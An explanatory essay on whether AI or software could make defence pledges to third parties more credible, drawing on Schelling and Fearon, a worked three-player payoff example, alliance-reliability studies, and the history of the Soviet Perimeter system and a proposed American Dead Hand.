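# Verifiable conditional commitments by AI systems to defend third parties

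## Why a promise to defend someone else is hard to believe

A defence pledge is a promise to intervene on the side of a third party if someone attacks it. States make such pledges in alliance treaties in the hope of preventing an attack, since an attacker who expects to face two opponents may leave the weaker one alone. Strategists call this extended deterrence, as distinct from a state's threat to defend itself. A state often has much weaker reasons to fight for someone else's territory than for its own, and the attacker can usually see this. During the Cold War the United States pledged to defend Western Europe against a Soviet army far stronger than the conventional forces facing it, so keeping the pledge would almost certainly have meant using nuclear weapons. Many Europeans and many Americans doubted that Washington would go that far (Slantchev 2014, *National Security Strategy*).

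Researchers who study cooperation among AI systems have suggested that software might make more believable commitments than people can. A program applies its rule as written, and others may be able to read that rule beforehand. An AI system acting for a defender might therefore deter attacks that a government's promise would not. Judging this idea requires knowing exactly why ordinary pledges are hard to believe, which game theorists and political scientists have studied since the 1950s.

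### Threats, promises and commitments

Slantchev defines a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward an opponent who goes along with them. A threat has to be carried out only if it fails, while a promise has to be carried out when it succeeds. A pledge to defend someone is a promise of help to the victim and a threat of a harder war to the attacker. The defender has to act only if the threat fails, so the pledge is easy to make, which is one reason to distrust it.

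*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes two kinds of threat. A country that threatens to fight if attacked is only describing what it would do anyway. A driver who threatens to ram any car that fails to give way would have no reason to do it when the moment came. He makes the threat because it will clear the road if the other driver believes it. Someone in his position would like to be committed when he makes the threat but free not to carry it out later, and the other side knows this.

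A commitment is credible when others believe that breaking it would be impossible or harmful to whoever made it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "hard" devices, which remove options (an invading army burns its boats), from "soft" ones, which attach a penalty to the tempting option. Schelling's example of a penalty is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. As Schelling also points out, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so a penalty is only as binding as the third party's refusal to renegotiate.

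A defence pledge is a conditional commitment, a binding rule for what an agent will do if others act in a stated way. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) represents such a rule as a function that assigns one reply to everything the other players might do. The defender's rule is to intervene if the attacker attacks and otherwise stay at home. This rule is short, but Dafoe and colleagues expect conditional commitments to be much harder to construct than unconditional ones. Anyone can take a step that is hard to reverse, but committing to a reply that depends on what someone else does later requires some mechanism to watch for the condition and enforce the reply.

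Every pledge needs a trigger, the observed event that activates it. This can also be a weakness, because an opponent can try to stay just short of the trigger. Slantchev calls this salami tactics and illustrates it with an imagined Soviet advance on West Berlin in which no single step is clearly the start of an invasion. The Soviets first send military advisers, then tanks to train local forces, then a division to calm some border incidents, and then they close the road to the city.

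### The bargaining model of war

War is expensive, so it is odd that rational leaders ever choose it. The standard model of war, from the political scientist Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from this puzzle. Suppose two players have to divide $100. Either can start a fight instead of bargaining, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each player, and neither will settle for less. Any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting, and the set of these splits is called the bargaining range.

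In general, let the whole stake be 1, let *p* be the first side's chance of winning, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two sides' costs of war. The first side will accept any share above *p* − *c*₁, and the second will concede any share below *p* + *c*₂. The gap between these limits equals the combined cost of fighting, so an acceptable deal exists whenever war is costly. A higher *p* shifts the range in the first side's favour but does not close it. The result assumes that the odds of victory have some true value, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the stake as finely as they like. Fearon allowed that an indivisible stake, such as a throne, could in principle leave no acceptable deal, though he doubted that this explained many wars. Powell (2006) later argued that acceptable deals exist even then.

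So a good explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from reaching or keeping a deal inside the range. Fearon found two convincing explanations. One is private information that its holder has reason to misrepresent. If both players in the $100 game feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. The other is a commitment problem, where a deal exists but one side would have an incentive to break it later. Defence pledges raise both problems. Fearon lists what a state's allies will and will not fight for among the facts that the state knows better than its rivals. A defender also has a commitment problem if its interest lies in staying out.

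### An attacker, a victim and a defender

In a simple numerical example, an attacker, A, and a victim, V, divide a stake of 100, of which A now holds 30 and V holds 70. If they fight alone, A wins everything with probability 0.7 and each side loses 10 in the fighting. If a defender, D, enters the war on V's side, A's chance of winning drops to 0.4 and its losses from fighting rise to 20, while V still loses 10. D values V's safety at 5 and loses 15 by intervening.

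| Outcome | A | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 30 | 70 | 5 |
| A attacks, D stays out | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| A attacks, D intervenes | 20 | 50 | −10 |

A's payoff of 60 is its expected winnings of 70 minus the 10 it loses in the war. The other war payoffs for A and V are calculated the same way. For simplicity, D gets the full 5 whenever it comes to V's aid and nothing when V fights alone. This makes intervention look better than it would if the 5 were instead multiplied by V's chance of winning, which would give D 1.5 for staying out and −12 for going in.

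We can predict what happens by working back from the last decision. If A attacks, D compares −10 for fighting with 0 for staying out, and stays out. A can predict this before moving, so it expects to fight only V, and it attacks because 60 is better than 30. V ends up with 20 instead of the 70 it had in peacetime, and D ends up with 0 instead of 5.

A binding pledge would have left D better off. If D could not stay out, A would be choosing between 20 and 30 and would keep the peace, so D would have its 5 without losing the 15. Schelling thought that treaties between strong and weak nations might remove this freedom to stay out, calling them "a device for surrendering an embarrassing freedom of choice". In the example, a penalty for staying out would deter A if it were larger than 10 and A knew about it. How much freedom states actually surrender in their treaties is a separate, empirical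 question.

### How much belief deterrence needs

The pledge can deter A even if A is not certain that D will intervene. Let *q* be the probability that A assigns to D's intervention. An attack is then worth 60(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 60 − 40*q* to A, and peace is worth 30. If A keeps the peace when indifferent, the pledge deters A when 60 − 40*q* ≤ 30, which means *q* is at least 0.75.

This standard is demanding, since an attacker who puts the odds of D coming at two in three still attacks. The threshold applies to what A believes, so D can deter A with a bluff or fail to deter it with a sincere promise. The threshold is also lower when A is more content with the peace. If A already held 40, a *q* of 0.5 would be enough, but if it held only 20, it would have to be certain that D would come. Slantchev notes that one can also deter a dissatisfied power by making the existing arrangement more attractive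 to it.

The same belief shifts the bargaining range. If V shares A's estimate, war is worth 20 + 30*q* to V, so V will concede up to 80 − 30*q* to A.

| Shared belief that D will intervene (*q*) | Least that A will accept | Most that V will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 65 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 57.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 |

The existing division gives A 30. With no belief in D, the range runs from 60 to 80, so the existing division is far outside it. The lower end falls to 30 when belief reaches 0.75, and with full belief the range runs from 20 to 50, which easily includes 30.

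The table also shows, as the three-outcome version does not, that A and V both prefer some divisions to war even when nobody believes D. V could avoid war by handing over at least another 30. An empty pledge may therefore lead to a concession instead of a war, so counting only wars could miss some failed pledges. V may still refuse, particularly if what it would hand over makes A stronger for the next round. Powell cites Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war as cases in which the object of the bargaining affected future bargaining power.

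The problem is worse if A and V disagree about whether D will help. Suppose V is sure that D will and A is sure that D is bluffing. V will concede no more than 50 and A will accept no less than 60, so the range has vanished. With A this sceptical, it vanishes as soon as V's confidence passes two-thirds. A pledge that reassures the victim without convincing the attacker can therefore cause a war that was avoidable without the pledge. Making the pledge verifiable, so that others can check it before a crisis tests it, would help a great deal because A and V could both look at the same evidence.

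Fearon argues that A would learn nothing by asking D what it will do, because a defender who would never fight gains as much from saying "I will fight" as one who means it. A should therefore ignore both. In July 1914 Russia was roughly in D's position, with Serbia as the victim and Austria-Hungary, backed by Germany, as the attacker. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had discounted such warnings, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

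A promise to defend someone else is informative when it involves a sacrifice or risk that an unwilling defender would avoid. Fearon's list of such signals includes signing an alliance treaty, stationing troops abroad, mobilising, and making a public statement that would lead citizens to punish their leader if it proved to be a lie. But many of the most effective signals work because they create a real risk of war, so a defender may have to make war more likely to show that it is serious.

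### Why software might do better

The case for AI systems starts from these failures. A doubts D's promise because A has to predict D's decision from D's interests, which favor staying out. If a program determined D's response to an attack, A might be able to read the program. A could also test a copy of it on many simulated attacks, which isn't possible with a president. And if the program acts by itself, D doesn't get to compare −10 with 0 after an attack.

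Dafoe and colleagues argue that technologies such as cryptographic protocols, trusted hardware and smart contracts let people delegate increasingly sophisticated commitments to non-human entities without a central authority, including commitments that depend on events in the world. Smart contracts are public programs on a blockchain that hold funds and run without their author's further consent. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, write that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their inner workings legible to others and at making complex conditional commitments. Much of the theoretical work on such commitments concerns programs that read each other's code before they act.

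All of this is a hypothesis. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their perfectly transparent agents as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve, and they wrote in 2023 that existing systems did not have these abilities. Reading a twenty-line program is also quite different from reading a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. And if D's government can still switch the program off, A will ask what the government would do after an attack, which again depends on the comparison between −10 and 0. In the example, a method of commitment succeeds if it raises A's belief to 0.75 or more while A is looking for reasons to doubt it.

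Openness may also help an attacker. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the case of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, so the country keeps them out, and the war happens even though it could have proved its strength. They propose a device that discloses information only to parties who have accepted suitable commitments in return. A defender who publishes its program faces a similar problem, because an attacker who can read what triggers a response knows exactly how large each encroachment can be without triggering one.

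Better commitment would help aggressors as well as defenders. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the ability to make promises believable also makes threats believable, and so serves coercion. If A first commits to attacking whatever D does, D's pledge can no longer deter A, and if D makes it anyway, the result is the bottom row of the payoff table. Schelling had already noticed that someone who expects a threat can defend himself by committing, before the threat is made, to the act it is meant to prevent. If everyone can commit quickly, everyone has a reason to hurry, and the outcome may be a commitment race, in which each party tries to bind itself first so that the others must adapt.

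### Rigid entry and chains of commitments

Rigid entry makes a pledge credible because nobody can stop it, but this also makes it dangerous when it is triggered by mistake. Slantchev discusses fully automatic retaliation as the extreme form of commitment and grants that it is perfectly credible, but he objects that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a scattered attack early will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. The chance of such an error is small, but if retaliation is automatic, any error leads to certain disaster. In the example, a false alarm lowers the three players' payoffs from 30, 70 and 5 to 20, 50 and −10. Letting a person check the alarm first would prevent much of this, but it would also give A a reason to hope that the person will decide against going in.

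Even a correct alarm can draw D into a war it doesn't want. D's pledge is worth making only because D expects it to deter A. If A attacks anyway, because it misjudged or never understood the rule, D has to fight. This is called entrapment, and a commitment without exceptions removes the usual ways out of it.

The other danger arises when there are several pledges. When D intervenes to defend V, A's side sees an attack on A. If A has a defender with the same kind of pledge, D's intervention triggers that pledge, and the new defender's entry may trigger another. Each pledge can look prudent by itself while together they turn a local war into a general one. If programs carry out the pledges, there may be no pause between steps for anyone to stop the escalation.

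Rules that refer to each other can also fail for purely logical reasons. Bastianello and Ismail show that a set of conditional strategies may determine no outcome, or more than one. For example, one defender of V might enter if and only if a second does, to avoid fighting alone, while the second enters if and only if the first stays out, because one defender is enough. No combination of actions satisfies both rules. If instead each enters exactly when the other does, both entering and both staying out satisfy the rules, so A could read both programs in full and still not know which outcome to expect.

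## State alliances: how binding defence treaties are, and why states keep them loose

NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, the best-known defence pledge in the world, takes away very little of its members' freedom to stay out of a war, although Schelling thought a treaty could remove that freedom. It came into force in August 1949 and now joins the United States and Canada to most of Europe. Under Article 5, the members consider an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America to be an attack on them all. Each must then help the victim at once by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The word "it" refers to the individual member, so each government chooses its own response and could argue that sending ammunition but no soldiers kept its promise.

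Other articles loosen the commitment further. Article 6 limits the pledge to a defined area that excludes Hawaii and the Falkland Islands. Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional procedures, which can mean waiting for a parliament to vote. Article 13 lets any member leave on a year's notice. No article sets a penalty for a member that does nothing.

The members must also decide whether the trigger has occurred. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, reads Article 5 as requiring them to vote on whether an event is an armed attack, although the text describes no voting procedure. When Storm reviewed the record for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment in *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), the members had invoked the article only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attackers were not a state, but the members accepted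 that the article applied because the attack came from abroad and struck one of them.

In the running example, A could work out from a treaty like this when D ought to respond, but not whether D would fight. If D sends only supplies, A may still gain by attacking V. A therefore has to estimate *q* from D's interests and politics, and that estimate can change while the treaty stays the same. Nieman and Gibler observe that the NATO members most exposed to Russian aggression are also the most sceptical that the alliance would defend them. Part of the debate in Washington is about how much weight such promises deserve. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?*, which cites the US National Security Strategy of 2025, challenges the habit of judging each foreign policy decision by whether it strengthens or weakens alliance commitments.

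### Ways to make a pledge more believable

Because the treaty text settles so little, governments that want others to believe them have to do more. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two methods. Leaders can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty if they later fail to follow through. The usual example is an audience cost, the punishment that voters or other observers inflict on a leader who breaks a public promise. Leaders can also sink costs by spending money on something like a mobilisation before anyone has tested the pledge.

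In the example, a penalty above 10 for staying out makes D intervene, so tying hands can make even a reluctant defender's pledge credible. Money that D has already spent doesn't affect its choice after an attack, because D has lost it either way. The spending can only help A learn what kind of defender it faces.

Suppose A can't tell whether D values V's safety at 5 or at 30. If A attacked, a defender that values it at 30 would fight, for a payoff of 15. If A kept the peace, that defender would get the full 30, so deterring A is worth 15 to it. Deterring A is worth only 5 to a reluctant defender, which values V's safety at 5 and wouldn't fight. If D visibly spends 10 before the crisis, A can conclude that D would fight, because a reluctant defender would lose more by spending the 10 than it could gain from peace. Sinking costs thus lets a defender that would fight prove it, but it doesn't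 help the original D, which would rather stay out.

Fearon advised leaders to tie their hands where they can, even though this locks them in and makes war more likely. Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, a study mainly of Cold War crises and alliances, argues that they hardly ever do. The evidence on public promises is mixed. The Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* reports an experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Participants read about a fictional invasion of an unnamed country, and the researchers varied whether the victim was an ally, whether it was a democracy, how much was at stake and whether intervention would be costly. They found that a formal alliance affects public support for sending troops. This does not show that citizens would punish a leader who failed to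 intervene. Gleditsch, reviewing Reiter's book, calls it a red flag if researchers cannot find clear cases of such punishment. The absence of clear cases is hard to interpret, since leaders who expect punishment will try to avoid it.

A defender can also station troops in the protected country. A small garrison cannot stop an invasion, but the deaths of its soldiers would make it harder for the defender to stay out, and Schelling saw the American force in West Berlin as such a tripwire. Reiter finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe for that purpose, and he doubts that attackers would expect a few deaths to lead to war.

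Larger deployments and other peacetime help can also change who is likely to win a war. According to Storm, the United States stationed up to 193,000 soldiers in Europe after 1945 and supplied many allies with weapons and training. Suppose D's weapons and training cut A's chance of beating V from 0.7 to 0.4 if V fought alone. An attack would then be worth 30 to A (40 minus 10), which is no better than peace, so A would not attack whether or not it believed D's promise. Reiter thinks alliances matter mainly because they let members coordinate their forces in peacetime, which makes them stronger together.

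Reputation may matter too, because a state that abandons one ally may lead the others to doubt it, and a state with many allies therefore has more to lose. Schelling saw American alliances this way. Armbruster and Friedman, of the think tank Defense Priorities, count 51 current US treaty allies. President Johnson believed in 1964 that an alliance bound the United States to defend South Vietnam, which fits Schelling's account. Reiter regards this case as an exception and argues that most American decision-makers did not think their alliances obliged them to fight.

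### How often allies have fought

To measure how often states keep these promises, researchers take a list of wars, identify the participants that had allies, and check whether the war met each treaty's conditions and whether the ally fought. Studies in the 1980s found that allies joined in about a quarter of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) compared what allies did with what each treaty promised, and found that they kept their promises 74.5% of the time. Many treaties cover only certain enemies or regions, and many do not require anyone to fight, so an ally that stayed out of a war had often broken no promise.

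Their sample ended in 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the same approach to 2003, and the rate fell to 50%. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025) used updated data covering two centuries and estimated that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances that a war invoked. The last column below shows what an attack would be worth to A in the running example if A took each rate as its *q*, compared with 30 for peace.

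| Estimate | Wars covered | Share honoured | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | 74.5% | 30.2 |
| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | About 67% | 33.3 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all pacts | 1816–2003 | 50% | 40 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | 41% | 43.5 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, later cases | 1945–2003 | 14% | 54.4 |

A would attack at all of these rates. The highest is only half a percentage point below the threshold of 0.75, but how close it comes has no significance because the threshold is based on invented payoffs.

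Much of the disagreement comes from the period after 1945, in which Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count only 6 of 43 pledges as honoured. They count a pledge as honoured only if the ally joins the war, which they define as contributing at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle. Storm shows that this rule leaves out substantial help short of fighting. When China began shelling the Taiwan-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu in August 1958, the United States sent Taiwan howitzers and air-to-air missiles, helped to convoy its supply ships and prepared plans for nuclear strikes. China declared a ceasefire that October. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann classify the American pledge as violated, although the treaty required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger" by its own constitutional processes.

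Other cases are also odd. When Honduras and El Salvador fought in 1969, the United States had defence treaties with both, so it could not have defended one without fighting the other. The Arab League's pact appears seven times in the post-war list, each time as a violation. Chiba and colleagues also find that alliances were less reliable after the Second World War, especially those with many members. They trace the lower figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

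Reiter allows for the treaties' flexible wording and finds no clear violations after 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann study much the same history but disagree with him about what the allies had promised. An attacker would also have difficulty telling what an ally had promised. If a defender can stay out of a war without breaking its treaty, a perfect record of keeping treaties is little reason to expect it to fight.

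None of these rates measures *q* directly, because attackers choose which pledges to test. For example, if 80 of 100 defenders would fight 95% of the time and the other 20 only 40% of the time, attackers who know which are which and have a threshold of 0.75 would attack only the allies of the 20 weak defenders. The recorded fulfilment rate would then be about 40%, although the average pledge would have held 84% of the time. Storm suspects a similar bias in the real figures. Wars tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% in the earlier period, and the tested American alliances do not include NATO.

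An empty pledge can lead to concessions, which create a bias in the other direction because they leave no war to count. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* reports that less reliable alliances deter fewer disputes, but that the disputes they fail to deter are less likely to escalate. In any case, an average over two centuries is much less useful to A than knowing what this particular D will do in this crisis.

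### Why states leave themselves a way out

Reiter argues that states could make their defence treaties more binding but don't want to. A binding pledge is more believable, but it removes the option of staying out of what he calls the wrong war, and governments value that option more than the extra credibility. He finds flexible language in every alliance treaty signed since 1945. When a government wants to strengthen a pledge, it usually makes a careful public statement about how it understands the treaty, and commits itself no further than it thinks necessary.

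The numerical example shows how such a preference could be rational. Without a pledge, D gets 0. With a binding pledge, it gets 5 if A keeps the peace and −10 if war comes anyway, perhaps through a misjudgement. If the probability of war despite the pledge is *w*, D's expected payoff from binding itself is 5 − 15*w*, so D should do it only if *w* is below one-third. More generally, if intervention reduces D's payoff by *c* instead of 15, the limit is 5/*c*. If a nuclear war raised that loss to 1,500, D would refuse to bind itself unless the risk of war was below 1 in 300, so it might reject even a pledge that would probably keep the peace.

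It is less clear how often alliances drag states into wars. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that allies can restrain the United States by offering its leaders a second opinion before an intervention and political cover when they decide against one. Armbruster and Friedman, whose think tank favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argue however that even "quasi-allies", states that the United States supports without a treaty duty to defend them, can pull it into trouble. If Reiter is right that states have kept their pledges loose, a low rate of entrapment in the past is poor evidence that binding pledges would be safe. His evidence also starts in 1945, so it leaves out the alliances of 1914.

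Reiter's argument is a serious problem for the idea that AI systems could supply the missing credibility. If governments have declined to tie their hands with the methods they already have, a better method may not interest them. Reiter expects them to refuse to let computers start wars, even though an experiment in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that automation can make a nuclear threat more believable. But he allows for exceptions, claiming only that states tie their hands rarely and under narrow circumstances. In the example, a defender facing a modest cost and a small risk of error would still gain by binding itself.

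### When protection makes the victim bolder

A believable pledge can also make the victim less cautious. Economists call this moral hazard, where someone protected from the consequences of a risk has less reason to avoid it. The problem doesn't arise in the original example, because V holds 70 and could expect at most 50 from a war. But if A holds 60 and V holds 40, and the war payoffs stay the same whoever starts it, war is worth 20 + 30*q* to V, which exceeds 40 once *q* passes two-thirds. V may then start a war that it would not have started alone, and D would lose 15 by fighting in it. V might also gain without fighting. If everyone is sure that D will come, V can insist on at least 50, and A would rather hand over 10 than fight them both.

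A vague pledge can sometimes restrain both sides. If A holds 55 and V holds 45, any *q* between about 0.13 and 0.83 deters A without tempting V. Storm explains that the United States similarly left its intentions in the Taiwan Strait unclear to discourage aggression by both China and Taiwan, whose leader, Chiang Kai-shek, still hoped to reconquer the mainland. During the 1958 crisis, American officials also hid their nuclear plans from Taiwan for fear of encouraging it to escalate.

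A more direct solution is to promise help only against an unprovoked attack. A then expects D to come if A starts the war, while V expects to fight alone if V starts it. In the example with the 60–40 split, V would get only 20 by starting a war, so it would keep its 40. Article 5 is limited in this way because it applies only to an armed attack on a member. It rests on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which NATO describes as belonging to a state that has suffered such an attack. Treaties can narrow the trigger further. When the United States joined the Southeast Asian pact in the 1950s, it accepted a duty to fight only against communist aggression, so the pact did not oblige it to help Pakistan against India in 1971.

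It can be hard to tell who provoked whom. If V masses troops on the border and A strikes first because it expects an invasion, V may have caused the war even though A fired the first shot. The victim can also influence whether the commitment applies. The American commitment to Taiwan covered Kinmen and Matsu only if holding them was necessary to defend Taiwan. By August 1958 Chiang had moved a third of his forces to these islands, within a few miles of the mainland, and losing them might then have brought down his government. Whatever his intention, the deployment helped bring the islands under American protection.

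Doubts about blame weaken both halves of the solution. Suppose D always fights when it considers an attack unprovoked. With the original division, A will still attack if it sees more than a one in four chance that D will blame V. With the 60–40 division, V gains by provoking a war if it has more than a two in three chance of persuading D that A was responsible. A government can weigh the evidence after the fighting starts, but this restores some of the discretion that made its promise doubtful. A program would need a definition of an unprovoked attack beforehand, based on events it could detect. For example, it might check whose forces crossed the border first, but V could provoke A without crossing the border.

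## The Soviet Perimeter system and an experiment on automated nuclear threats

The best-known attempt to let sensors and machinery carry out a military commitment is Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation also called Dead Hand. Perimeter guarded the Soviet Union itself rather than a third party, and it addressed a different weakness from the one in D's promise. D's promise is doubtful because D would rather stay out of the war, whereas Soviet leaders had strong reasons to retaliate for a nuclear attack on their own country but might have died before they could give the order. Like Perimeter's designers, anyone who automated a defence pledge would have to choose which events count as an attack and how much to leave to human judgement.

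### How Perimeter worked

Soviet designers devised Perimeter in the 1970s, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, traces it to the fear of "decapitation", a strike that kills a country's leaders before they can respond (Daily Kos interview, 2009). NATO was then preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, believed that these missiles could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they couldn't reach most Soviet missiles (Mishulovich, *Summary of Interview*).

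In peacetime, the Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, as Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The country's leaders first had to activate the system by sending a "preliminary command", probably after a conference call that included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. This command opened the channels that could carry a launch order and authorised a reserve command post to issue one under certain conditions. In Blair's account, the activation message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, and in a real crisis it would probably have gone to a radio bunker 40 miles south of Moscow.

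Once active, the system monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. Accounts differ slightly on what its sensors measured, but together they list light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. An American interviewer, John Hines, asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, replied that it was switched off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis.

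If the sensors registered an explosion, the system checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If the link worked, the leaders could decide for themselves whether to launch. If it was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to lower-ranking officers in a protected bunker. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) gives the number of officers as three.

The final step was the launch of command rockets, which would fly over the country for about 30 minutes and broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles, bypassing their crews. Blair describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which a command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but the test seemed unremarkable to analysts.

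Accounts differ on how much choice the officers in the bunker had. Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that nobody would have needed to push a button, and in Blair's version the crew only performed some mechanical procedures. Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the system, told Hines that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's own advice (National Security Archive, *Interview with Viktor M. Surikov*). Podvig, drawing on Soviet documents, also concludes that the system never operated in a fully automatic mode. On this evidence, Perimeter was only partly automatic, since people had to switch it on and someone in the chain of command still had to judge the situation before a launch.

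### A deterrent kept secret

The documents that Podvig cites describe a proposal from the 1980s that would have been much closer to a public commitment. In a period of threat, the Soviet Union would have switched on the automatic mode and notified its adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. Too few Soviet leaders supported the idea. Moscow never tried to explain even the basic principles of its nuclear command procedures to Washington, and Blair's article on Perimeter appeared in the *New York Times* almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

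Field recalls a scene in the film *Dr. Strangelove* in which the American president's adviser complains to the Soviet ambassador that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. To see why in the running example, suppose D secretly installs a program that always intervenes. A still expects D to stay out, so A attacks, and the program takes D into a war that leaves D with −10. D would have had 0 without the program, and 5 if A had known about the program and believed it would intervene.

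Secrecy weakened Perimeter as a deterrent but didn't make it useless. American planners could never be sure that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation, particularly as their own side had prepared for the same problem. Blair reports that American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter may also have calmed the Soviet leaders, who had less reason to launch at the first alarm if they trusted that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. This benefit didn't depend on the Americans knowing about the system.

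An announcement might not have worked anyway. The Soviet Union's 1982 declaration that it would not use nuclear weapons first met with considerable scepticism. The interviews with Korobushin and Surikov suggest that Perimeter would have been hard to verify, since the two insiders spoke to the same American after the Cold War and disagreed about whether the automatic trigger existed. An attacker in A's position would have learned very little from either man about the probability of retaliation.

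### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and a few minutes later it reported several more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the visual picture from the satellites didn't confirm a launch. Petrov also knew that the system was new, and he thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real attack would involve many more missiles, so he reported a false alarm. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting conditions.

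Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig thinks the danger is somewhat exaggerated. The alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, regardless of what Petrov did, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. At most, the leaders would have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions on Soviet soil. Korobushin's account is less reassuring, because he said his main objective was a system able to launch as soon as it detected an attack. But he also said that radar had to confirm the satellites' warning first. The evidence therefore favours Podvig's view, although that view assumes officials would have followed the procedure in one of the tensest periods of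 the Cold War.

The case for a human check doesn't depend on how close the world came to war that night. The equipment had passed its tests, so a program that fired on the satellite warning alone would have fired. Petrov dismissed the warning partly because of what he knew about politics and strategy. A programmer could write some of this knowledge into a rule, such as one that ignores any attack with fewer than 20 missiles, but an attacker who could read the rule would then send 19.

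Perimeter wouldn't have launched in response to this alarm, because it required actual explosions and the loss of the leadership. This made it slower but much harder to trigger by accident. Early-warning systems don't have this protection. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran a training exercise for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. The simulated missile attack from China set off an alarm at every higher command centre, and the army command cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

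### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, published an article called *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, which proposed that the United States build its own system. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and AI had left American leaders too little time to detect an attack and order a response. According to Field, they considered several other remedies, including better protection for retaliatory forces and a willingness to attack first on warning. They preferred an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect the attack and direct the response itself.

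The American system would have been riskier than Perimeter in one important way, because it would have assessed incoming threats itself and would not necessarily have waited for a nuclear explosion. It would therefore have relied on the kind of evidence that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983.

Horowitz told Field that no country has ever fought a nuclear missile war, so engineers would have to train the system entirely on simulated attacks. He also worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. In one study, pilots said they would not believe an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence, but in a simulator they did, and afterwards they remembered supporting evidence that had never existed. An officer in Petrov's position might believe a false warning in the same way. Finally, Horowitz questioned the need for such speed, because a country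 that can still retaliate after absorbing an attack doesn't have to respond within minutes. He thought the American government was confident that it could retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike happens only after a country has already suffered a first one.

An enemy could also try to deceive the system by manipulating its input data. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, notes that AI systems have long been vulnerable to this. He doubts that any leader, elected or authoritarian, would give a machine the most important decision of their life.

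The United States, Britain, France and China have stated that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Horowitz. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control these weapons, and an American defence law for 2025 also calls for a human role in nuclear decisions. Singer thinks the two presidents agreed so easily because neither would have considered anything else.

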